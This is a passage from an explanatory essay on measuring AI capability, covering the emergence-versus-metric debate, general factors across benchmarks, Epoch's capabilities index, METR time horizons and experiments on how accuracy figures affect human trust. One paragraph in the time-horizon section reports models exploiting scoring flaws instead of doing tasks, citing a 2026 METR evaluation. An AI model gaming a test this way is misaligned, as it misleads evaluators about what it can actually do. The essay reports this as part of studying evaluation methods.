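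The assumption of independence is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, and tokens are not all equally hard. A forgotten carry in a sum can make several digits wrong, so mistakes tend to occur together. In an extreme case, a model might get 80 percent of its answers completely right and every token of the rest wrong. Its *p* would be 0.80, but its exact-match score would be 80 percent instead of the 11 percent predicted under independence, and the jump would disappear.

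For a given average accuracy per token, unequal difficulty lowers the exact-match score. A model that always gets nine tokens right and gets the tenth right half the time has an average accuracy of 0.95 and an exact-match score of 50 percent. If it instead got each token right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would score about 60 percent. If the first model suddenly mastered the tenth token, its exact-match score would rise from 50 to 100 percent, but its average would rise only from 0.95 to 1. So a metric that averages over tokens can hide a real jump in the one step that limited the model's success.

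### Three kinds of test

Experiments can test whether the formula is good enough despite these faults. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. By exact match, the models showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must be added, removed or replaced to correct the answer. These scores improved smoothly with model size. Because the answers were the same, only the metric could have changed the shape of the curve.

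When tested on more questions, even the smallest model got more sums exactly right than it would have by guessing, so it had scored zero earlier because the test had too few questions to detect its low accuracy. Accuracy also fell with each extra digit roughly as the formula predicts.

The second kind of test used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks. At most 5 of its 39 metrics showed any jumps, although abilities that really emerged should produce jumps under any reasonable metric. In Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for over 92 percent of cases. That figure partly reflects how popular the two metrics are, but BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and the jumps were missing under most of the other metrics. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on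 which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, the jumps disappeared.

Finally, they created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got bigger. But when they counted only the pictures whose error was below a cutoff they had chosen, the ability to reconstruct pictures seemed to emerge suddenly. Networks that read handwritten characters also improved steadily on single characters, but their scores jumped when only getting several right in a row counted as correct.

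This last result shows that a metric can produce a jump without any sudden change in the systems. It can't show that every jump in language models has the same cause, and the paper explicitly allows that some abilities may really emerge. Schaeffer went further in public, telling Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

The 2022 evidence also has a simpler statistical problem. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten families of models, which gives tens of thousands of combinations in which to look for a jump. Some of them would probably show one by chance, even if no abilities emerged.

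### Thresholds under continuous metrics

The most substantial reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They doubted that model size was the right horizontal axis, since a small model trained on plenty of good text can beat a larger one. Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, did better on MMLU than GPT-3, with 175 billion. So they trained more than 30 models from scratch and compared them by pre-training loss, the log loss each model reached on its training text.

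They tested the models on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in each language, models of every size did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

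To find out whether the metric had caused this, Du and colleagues scored the exam questions in two continuous ways. The probability that the model gave to the right option started to rise at the same threshold, but the Brier score began to improve earlier. The earlier improvement seems at first to support Schaeffer and colleagues.

Du and colleagues argue that the early improvement came from less confident predictions and had nothing to do with answering questions. Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and each is right equally often. The Brier score adds up the squared errors on all four options, so lower is better. A model that always gives A 100 percent scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75. The second model's error is half as large, but neither model uses any information about the questions. On this view, an improvement counts only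 once the score is below 0.75.

They suspect that the same thing happened with LaMDA, and that only the largest LaMDA model did better than one that spreads its probability evenly. This is less certain than the general argument because it depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

Log loss on the right answer has a similar weakness. A model may learn that the answer to some history questions is usually a date, and so give more probability to right and wrong dates alike. Its log loss improves, but it is no better at choosing between them. Du and colleagues cite an earlier study by Xia and colleagues in which models first gave more probability to both right and wrong options, and began to distinguish them only at the end of training. The log-loss measurements in the 2022 paper are therefore weaker evidence that small models were gradually learning the tasks.

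The results support a weaker claim than Wei and colleagues made. The models showed no sign of the ability until their loss fell below 2.2, and then their scores rose gradually rather than suddenly. Du and colleagues applied the continuous metrics only to the exam questions, so we don't know whether the threshold on the word problems would remain under those metrics. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their models, because log loss depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens.

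More evidence of transitions appeared in 2025, though some of it is weak. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a tiny model with 3.6 million parameters to write like Shakespeare one letter at a time. They tracked the average length of its words, how many were real words and how varied its vocabulary was. Several of these measures changed together early in training, while the log loss showed nothing unusual. They argue that the transition can't be an effect of the metric because their measures have no arbitrary cutoff. But a string of letters is a real word only if every letter fits, so counting real words is much like scoring by exact match. The study also followed one small model through training, whereas the original dispute was about models of different sizes.

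Repeated training may provide a better test, because developers start a network with random settings and two runs of the same design can turn out differently. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, reports that results from different random starts sometimes fall into two separate groups, while the average over many runs changes gradually with scale. If so, a smooth average could hide that each model either learned the task or didn't. Evaluators usually see only one model of each size, so chance would then affect where the jump seems to occur.

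### When a nearly right answer is useless

Someone can accept everything Schaeffer and colleagues say about arithmetic and still prefer exact match. The sum of 4,218 and 3,561 is 7,779. The answers 7,778 and 2,779 each have one wrong digit, so token edit distance scores them equally if each digit is a token, although one is off by 1 and the other by 5,000. An accountant can't use either answer. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches a stranger, and a program with one wrong character may not run.

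For work like this, the steep curve reflects a real change in usefulness. A model that gets 11 percent of long answers right is not worth having, so a customer who replaces it with one that gets 90 percent right gains a useful tool. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want. They knew of no study of whether people's judgements have thresholds of this kind.

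For other tasks, a nearly right answer is almost as useful as a right one. A summary with one clumsy word is still a good summary, and scoring by exact match would make it look as if models learned to summarize more suddenly than they did. But counting correct tokens isn't always fairer. The translation that said "horse" instead of "house" got only one word in nine wrong, but that error changed the meaning of the sentence.

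Even where exact match is the right metric, the jump may still be predictable. A developer who sees *p* rise from 0.80 to 0.90 as models grow can estimate when it will reach 0.99, and calculate that exact match will then be about 90 percent. If the developer measures only exact match on a small test, the scores may all be zero until the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, or much larger tests when exact match is needed.

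Their evidence doesn't establish that such forecasts work, because they explained the results of existing models rather than predicting a new one's. A forecast based on p¹⁰ will also go wrong if mistakes cluster or one step is much harder than the others. Wei and colleagues had found that they could not predict from log loss at what size an ability would appear. Berti and colleagues describe several forecasting methods proposed since then, including some that start from the loss.

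### What remains of emergence

The claim that GPT-3 suddenly learned arithmetic depended on the metric. The same answers show gradual progress under another metric, and longer tests revealed some ability in small models. The evidence on multiple-choice tests is more mixed. Changing the metric removed the jumps in LaMDA's scores, but Du and colleagues' objection to the Brier score is mathematically correct, and the threshold they found on exam questions also appeared in the probability of the right option. A developer with only the weaker models would have seen no sign of the later improvement on those questions.

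The claim that abilities appear at a certain model size has held up less well, for reasons other than the metric. Wei and colleagues had already warned that the same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. Better training text may be part of the reason.

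Anderson had written about emergence fifty years before the 2022 definition, and physicists had studied phase transitions for even longer. This is therefore not a clear case of Gigerenzer's tools-to-theories heuristic, in which a method of analysis supplies the concept. But the scoring rules did make abilities appear either present or absent. The 2022 definition covers abilities that are "not present" in smaller models, and the evidence for their absence was a score near chance. By that standard, a model that gets half the digits of every sum right can't add at all, though someone who looked at its wrong answers would say it had begun to learn.

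The dispute changed how some researchers work. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering (2024)* treats continuous metrics as the most important for detecting emergence, and cites Schaeffer and colleagues as the reason. But the 2022 definition is still in use. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues gives it, and adds that researchers have contested the suddenness. *Emergence (2025)*, a review covering physics, biology, the social sciences and computing, keeps the comparison with phase transitions and notes that the paper by Wei and colleagues had more than 5,500 citations after four years.

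Other writers define emergence without relying on the shape of the curve. Berti and colleagues note that people often call an ability emergent because a model picked it up while learning to predict text, without specific training. An ability can be emergent in this sense even if it improved steadily. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the argument over metrics misses the point. He considers a network's ability to recognise cats emergent because it belongs to the network as a whole and not to any one artificial neuron. Under this definition, emergence doesn't depend on how anyone scores the network, but it is so common that the term no longer distinguishes arithmetic from any other learned ability.

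Berti and colleagues prefer a stricter standard from a 2025 paper by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell. Under this standard, an ability is emergent if the network has organised itself so that a simple description of some internal mechanism explains the behaviour without the details of millions of individual weights. A sudden jump in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient. To show that an ability is emergent, researchers would have to find the mechanism, then alter it and see whether the behaviour changes. They have begun to find such mechanisms for a few abilities, but have not yet looked for them in most of the 137 that Wei listed as emergent in 2022.

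## Is AI competence one quantity on one scale?

The researchers who argued about emergence looked at one ability at a time, such as adding four-digit numbers, but forecasters often want a single figure for how capable an AI model is overall. Statisticians can produce one with a latent-variable model, which explains many observed scores by a few unobserved quantities. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether such a figure describes something real or only summarises the scores.

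### Spearman's general factor

In that year the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as classics and mathematics. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, contributed to every test. In the simplest version of his model, a child's mark on test *i* is

xᵢ = λᵢ g + eᵢ

where eᵢ is everything specific to that test, including luck, and λᵢ, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on *g*. If the marks and *g* all have a standard deviation of 1, and the specific parts have nothing to do with *g* or with one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 will therefore have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

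An analyst can also work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. Multiplying the first test's two correlations, 0.72 and 0.63, and dividing by the third, 0.56, gives 0.81. This is the square of the first test's loading, so *g* accounts for 81 percent of the variation in marks on that test. Factor analysis does the same kind of calculation for many tests at once and can look for several factors instead of one.

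In 1916 another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that such correlations can appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A factor analysis will find a strong general factor solely because the tests overlap, even though no single ability contributes to all of them.

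### One index from many benchmarks

Spearman's method works best when everybody takes the same tests, but developers rarely run old and new models on the same benchmarks. Item response theory, another method from psychological testing, gets round this by estimating the difficulty of the questions along with the ability of the people. In a common version, someone with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

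P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates people just above that level from people just below it. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. If *a* is 1, someone one unit above the difficulty has a 73 percent chance, and someone two units above has 88 percent.

The research organisation Epoch uses nearly the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index, but with whole benchmarks in place of questions. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* should be about

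score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope.

Suppose model A scores 50 percent and model B scores 88 percent on an easy benchmark with a slope of 1. B is then two units ahead of A. On a harder benchmark with the same slope, B scores 27 percent and model C scores 73 percent, so C is two units ahead of B. C is therefore four units ahead of A, even though no benchmark tested both. Epoch's researchers used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

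As with Chatbot Arena's ratings, only differences between scores matter, so the researchers had to choose a zero and a unit. They gave WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Because the zero is arbitrary, the ratio of two scores is meaningless, just as a day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as a day at 10. On this scale, the first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.65, which is 46 percent higher. The published index uses a different scale, on which, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which is only 15 percent higher.

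The index accounts for about 81 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, but the researchers accept that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses pictures. Greg Burnham, who analysed nearly the same data, found a second dimension that he called "Claudiness", meaning strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

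The index also depends on how people divide up their tests. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered each separately, that benchmark would count about twice as much, even though no model had answered any new questions.

### A general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for Spearman's pattern in language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, reports that they started with the 3,862 models on a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates and other redundant entries. They expected to find the divisions that psychologists use for human abilities, such as reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing.

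A model with those divisions didn't fit the scores. One that fitted acceptably had a factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge, and a general factor that Ilić and Gignac called "artificial general ability". Every test depended heavily on the general factor, which had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation in scores.

An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. They analysed only 29 AI models, and their statistical model fitted poorly by the usual standards. But the two studies also used different benchmarks, and Thomson's argument is a reason to expect the factors to change with the tests.

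### Why do the scores rise together?

Larger models usually do better at almost everything, so a mixture of large and small ones will produce correlations between abilities even if they have nothing else in common. Kearns thinks this explains the general factor. He analysed 4,395 AI models on 19 sets of difficult puzzles. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variation the puzzles shared and rose with the AI models' size. He then added size to the factor model as a variable, and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line as capability grows. The dominant factor disappeared, and three smaller ones accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent, so he concluded that the general factor was illusory.

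His other results don't support such a strong conclusion. When he used the S-shaped curve without size, he got almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 percent). So the shape of the curve, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the factor. His model predicted scores on unseen puzzles better on average than its main rival, but the difference was not statistically significant. And when he adjusted the scores themselves for size, the average correlation between puzzles fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

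A model's general ability could also be real and still depend on its size. Twelve-year-olds read and calculate better than six-year-olds, so the two skills would be strongly correlated in a school with children of all ages. The older children's greater ability would be real, but the correlation wouldn't show that learning to read helps a child calculate.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and concluded that the general factor is real and stable. They compared six possible structures and preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a second factor specific to its benchmark. Larger models scored much higher on the general factor. Once they accounted for this factor, size made little further difference to scores on most benchmarks, though it still mattered for a broad test of academic knowledge.

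They also found that benchmark names are a poor guide to which questions belong together, because their more flexible statistical models still fitted well after they shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random. Ranking the AI models by the general factor also changed the top of the leaderboard. Only one model from the original top 1 percent stayed there, although about 90 percent of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. The factor is therefore more useful for telling strong models from weak ones than for picking the best.

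Thousands of models also provide less evidence than thousands of people would. Many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models, so they share most of their training data and many of their mistakes. An analyst who treats them as independent will be too confident in the results. Hardy and colleagues allowed for this dependence by modelling differences between the people and organisations that submitted the entries.

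Commercial pressure may also explain why scores in different subjects rise together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests that companies may work on each subject separately, for example by buying training data for it, and release a model only when it has improved in many subjects. Scores would then rise together even if getting better at law did not make a model better at chemistry. The article also suggests that the cause could instead be an underlying general capability, perhaps related to how much material a system can reason about coherently at one time.

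Correlations between finished models can't settle this. A developer could test it by training a model further in mathematics alone and seeing whether its legal work improves. Hardy and colleagues have some observational evidence that training can improve one ability while weakening another. Models tuned to follow instructions did better on an instruction-following benchmark, as expected, but tended to do worse on the part of their score specific to a story-reasoning benchmark. An average of the two scores could stay the same while both abilities changed.

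The choice of benchmarks also matters. Benchmark makers want to distinguish the best current models, and in recent years they have made many tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Developers have trained newer models for the same kinds of work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the frontier advanced by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. The models may really have started to improve faster, or the newer benchmarks may have been better at detecting the kind of improvement the models made. In simulations with no acceleration, the paper's method falsely detected it 38 percent of the time on average.

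### Profiles of demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues start with the questions instead of the correlations. They wrote rubrics for grading a question's demands on different kinds of knowledge and on abilities such as verbal comprehension, attention and awareness of one's own thinking. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded questions from existing benchmarks, and the researchers compared its grades with people's.

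Translating "Il pleut des cordes" requires knowledge of an idiom but hardly any reasoning, while translating a contract with three nested exceptions requires much more comprehension and attention. If a model does the first well and the second badly, its overall translation score doesn't show why. A profile can show that the model handles high demands for one kind of knowledge but only low demands for attention. An evaluator can find the model's level on each scale by finding the level of demand at which its success rate drops to about half.

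The results of factor analysis depend on which models are in the sample. If someone uploads a thousand copies of a weak model to the leaderboard, the correlations change, and the other models' factor scores may change too. A model's demand profile depends only on its own answers and the questions' grades. Zhou and colleagues also use the grades to predict whether a model will succeed on questions it hasn't seen, which an overall score can't do if the new questions are unlike the old ones.

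Researchers still have to decide which demands to grade. The scales draw on research into human psychology and animal cognition as well as AI, and the researchers acknowledge that every such classification reflects a culture. They also check that the rubrics make sense to people, but this doesn't guarantee that the rubrics divide up a language model's abilities correctly. Ilić and Gignac had already tried human categories on AI models without success, although they fitted those categories to total scores rather than grading individual questions.

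Profiles don't refute the general factor either, since the models that are strongest on one scale may also be strongest on the others. A profile is more useful than a single score for deciding whether a model can translate contracts. It may be less useful for judging how fast AI is improving, because its scales can move at different speeds.

### Does capability have a unit?

We can talk about the speed of improvement only if we know that one unit means the same amount everywhere on the scale. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) draws on a theory in which measurement means finding numbers that preserve observed relations between things. For example, if one system is at least as capable as another, it should get at least as high a number. But this relation only puts systems in order, and doesn't show that the step from 130 to 140 is the same size as the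 step from 140 to 150.

Epoch's formula appears to supply equal steps, but they depend on the curve that the researchers chose. Suppose we replace each model's capability C with Y = e^C, and each benchmark's difficulty D with d = e^D. The formula becomes

score = Y^α / (Y^α + d^α)

and predicts exactly the same scores as before. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the C scale, which is a straight line. On the Y scale, the same models multiplied their capability by about 1.7 every year. No benchmark result could show that one description is right and the other wrong, because both fit every result equally well. So the straight line on a graph of the index is partly a consequence of how its designers drew the axis.

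*Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic research on AI, uses differences on Epoch's index to measure gaps in capability. The audit repeated part of the analysis with a rival index, and two of the main effects still went in the same direction. This agreement is good evidence about which models are better, but it doesn't establish how large the gaps are.

Thermometers once had a similar problem, because mercury and alcohol don't expand in exactly the same way as they warm. Physicists eventually used a theory of heat to define temperature independently of any particular liquid. Nobody has a comparable theory of capability. Perrier wants researchers to develop better foundations for measurement, and argues that until they do, what counts as AI capability depends on the procedures and scales we choose. Perrier's view is close to Bridgman's operationalism, though Perrier doesn't claim that capability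 is only the result of a procedure.

### Time as a unit

METR, the organisation that asked software maintainers to review AI-written code, measures models in a familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent.

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in 2025. They collected tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as recognising which of several files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take many hours. METR timed people with relevant skills doing the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that one person finished in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR estimated the length instead.

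It then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Epoch infers the difficulty of its benchmarks from models' scores, whereas METR bases difficulty on how long people take. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to two.

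On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter, or about 3.42 doublings. At 80 percent success the odds are 4 to 1, so

β = ln(4) / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

Every time the length of the task doubles, the odds of success fall by about a third. With this slope, the curve gives the following success rates:

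| Human time for the task | Predicted success (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96 |
| 27 minutes | 80 |
| 1 hour | 71 |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50 |
| 8 hours | 43 |
| 16 hours | 33 |

So a model with a horizon of nearly five hours fails almost three in ten tasks that take a person one hour, and completes a third of those that take two working days. If we extend the curve to 99 percent success, the horizon is about seven seconds. That figure isn't reliable, since it lies far from the part of the curve that determines the nearly five-hour horizon, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

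The choice of success threshold can also change the ranking, as the choice of scoring rule for repeated attempts did. At the 50 percent threshold, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, shorter than that of Claude Opus 4.5. At 80 percent, its horizon was 32 minutes, slightly longer than Claude's. Its success rate fell more steeply than Claude's as tasks got longer.

METR's 50 percent figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was also very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR used a revised set of tasks and put the same model's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, which a correction in March lowered to 4 hours 53 minutes. These changes are small compared with the interval, but they came entirely from the measurement, since the model was the same.

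Models also sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. When this happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR gave three values for the model's horizon, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider them robust. If a hypothetical model solves five tasks out of ten honestly, cheats on two and fails three, its success rate is 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 63 percent if the two tasks are left out. The model's outputs are the same in each case, and evaluators have to decide whether finding a way round the test is part of the ability they are measuring.

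### What a time horizon leaves out

METR has repeatedly warned against reading too much into horizons. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for five hours, because the hours measure how long a person would take, and the model may finish much sooner or later. It also doesn't mean that the model could do any five-hour job. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and have clear goals that a program can check, while a real job may involve vague instructions, colleagues and things that nobody wrote down. In May 2026 METR added that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

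The length of a task also depends on who does it. On some of METR's own programming work, its staff were about ten times faster than the outside people it had hired to do timed tasks, who didn't know the code. So a task that takes a newcomer ten hours may take one hour for the person who would normally do it. If all the times were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but their doubling time would stay the same. This is a good reason to trust the trend more than any single horizon.

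The trend depends in turn on the mixture of tasks. If a set contains tasks lasting from 1 to 1,024 minutes, with equal numbers in each of the ten doublings, a model that improves enough to do tasks twice as long will solve roughly another 10 percent of the set. If models gain 10 percentage points a year, their horizons will double every year. In METR's data, too, the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the percentage of tasks solved. The same results can therefore produce an exponential graph of horizons and a fairly straight graph of scores.

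The horizon is still more than a relabelled score, because no curve based on human time would have fitted if AI systems failed at random regardless of task length. But the curve has a weakness, which is that it uses one slope for both short and long tasks. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 credit for all the short tasks it failed would lower its horizon by about a quarter, because the extra successes would make the fitted curve steeper, so it would reach 50 percent at a shorter task length. That result would be hard to defend as a judgement of competence, since the model would have done strictly better.

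Measuring a model's time horizon in minutes doesn't make minutes a unit of capability. On METR's revised scale, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this single update would have added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. On a logarithmic scale, the update is about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight between a one-minute horizon and Claude Opus 4.5. The logarithmic scale seems much more reasonable, but we have no basis for choosing it beyond that impression.

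Human working times suggest that the logarithm of the time horizon is the better guide to ability. A mathematics student might need weeks for a problem that a professor solves in an hour, but few people would say that the professor is a hundred times better at mathematics. If the time a task takes rises exponentially with its difficulty, steady progress in ability will produce exponential growth in horizons. Someone who wants to know how much paid work AI can do might still prefer hours, because employers pay for hours, but would also need to know how many of those tasks the model can do reliably in a real workplace and how much checking they would require.

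### Forecasting in doublings

Forecasters like time horizons because a future value seems easy to imagine. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a formula for converting its capability scores into horizons in minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The researchers fitted the formula to about 60 percent of the models with known horizons and checked it on the rest. It accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. By this formula, a gain of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which means the horizon doubles about every four months.

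They then extended the trend to October 2028, when the best model would score about 4.4. They describe this as a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. But their published formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, which is closer to a full working year. Because the formula is exponential, an error of only 0.19 in the capability score doubles or halves the forecast.

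The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI might automate AI research, uses the same unit. It extends the trend in the 80 percent horizon until the horizon reaches the length that an AI would need to take over the programming at an AI company. The group has considered requirements from about 3 years of human work to about 125 years. Going from 3 to 125 years takes only 5.4 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the higher requirement delays the forecast by less than two years. The delay would be shorter if each doubling took less time than the last, which the group's forecasts allow for.

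METR can't time people on a 125-year project. Such a project would need a team, and a team divides up and checks work in ways that one person doesn't. At this length, the horizon becomes a variable in a theory of how AI will progress rather than a measurement. Gigerenzer described a similar change in psychology, where methods for analysing data became descriptions of the mind.

But the evidence suggests that these forecasters are more likely to be using a convenient measure than to have taken their idea of competence from it. In 2023, two years before METR's paper, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had already suggested classifying AI systems by how long human experts would need for the tasks the systems can do. The AI Futures Project also has to judge separately how long a horizon an automated programmer would need. Its members already have an idea of what such a programmer would do, and use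 the horizon to estimate when one will exist.

The clearest sign that metrics shape ideas of AI competence is the habit of saying that AI capability is growing exponentially. According to Epoch AI, the logarithm of the time horizon closely followed the capabilities index until METR's tasks became too easy for the best models. For the models where the two measures matched, progress looked like a fairly straight line on the index but like explosive growth when horizons were given in hours. Gigerenzer's test of borrowed features applies here because the exponential shape comes from the unit. A forecaster can use doublings to estimate when AI will complete a month-long programming task without assuming that capability follows any particular curve. But someone who says that Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice as capable as Claude Opus 4.5 because its horizon is more than twice as long has mistaken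 a property of METR's scale for a fact about the two models.

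## Do metrics change what people believe about AI today?

Someone who hears that one model's time horizon is twice as long as another's may conclude that the model is twice as capable. To find out how much scores influence beliefs, researchers have to study people as well as the formulas used to calculate the scores. Experiments provide the strongest evidence, because the experimenter decides who sees which score and can compare their beliefs afterward. Interviews record how people say they use scores. Research papers and company announcements show which scores are reported and how they are described, but not what readers conclude from them.

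### The same predictions with different scores

One direct way to test whether metrics change beliefs is to give people different scores for the same outputs. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran such a test with 1,994 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each worker read information about 40 real speed dates, including how one person had rated the other, and predicted whether that person would want a second date. The worker then saw a computer model's prediction and could switch to it.

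Every worker saw the same predictions from the model. But the researchers told some workers that the model had been right for 60 percent of a large group of other speed daters, and told others 70, 90 or 95 percent. They told a fifth group nothing about the model's accuracy. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that made identical predictions for the 40 dates.

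The stated accuracy affected how often workers switched to the model's answer and how much they said they trusted it. Halfway through, each worker learned that the model had got 80 percent of the first 20 dates right. The stated accuracy still mattered after that, but less. In a second experiment, the stated accuracy still had an effect when the model had got all 20 right, but little or none when it had got only 11 right. Paying some workers ten cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

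This was a fairly sensible way to treat the numbers. Twenty predictions are a small sample, and a model that is right 90 percent of the time will get 16 or fewer right in about 13 percent of such samples. A worker who had heard "90 percent" and then saw 16 correct answers therefore had good reason to keep the earlier figure in mind. But the same model would get 11 or fewer right in less than one sample in 10,000, which is good reason to stop believing the figure.

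The experiment therefore shows that a metric can change what people believe about a system, but not that it can change their idea of what competence is.

Later studies suggest that accuracy figures are influential but hard to use well. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that whether people followed a model generally depended more on its stated and observed accuracy than on its confidence in its predictions. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to explain an accuracy figure, which helped people understand it but didn't necessarily help them decide when to rely on the system.

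A score also has more effect when it contradicts what people expected. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) had people read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI adviser's guess and could switch to it. The researchers assembled three advisers from GPT-4's guesses so that they were right 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

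Participants who didn't know how bad the worst adviser was followed it so often that they did worse than they had alone. Those who knew its accuracy relied on it less and avoided this loss. With the best adviser, knowing the accuracy made little difference, because people already expected an AI adviser to be about that good. People who have no score evidently act on the idea they already have of what AI can do. Each adviser came with its own five transcripts, and people found the worst adviser's transcripts hardest, so comparisons between advisers are less reliable than comparisons between people who had the same adviser.

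### Judging a model from a few answers

Where does that idea come from? Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI as they would judge another person. If someone fails an easy question, we conclude that they aren't very able, but if they fail a hard one, we learn much less. Suppose a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one gets 95 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones right, and a weak one gets 60 and 20 percent. Then

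P(strong | fails an easy question) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 0.11

P(strong | fails a hard question) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 0.33

The reasoning is sound as long as the questions people find hard are also hard for the system. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. It got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for people, but it was no more likely to fail the problems people found hard than the ones they found easy.

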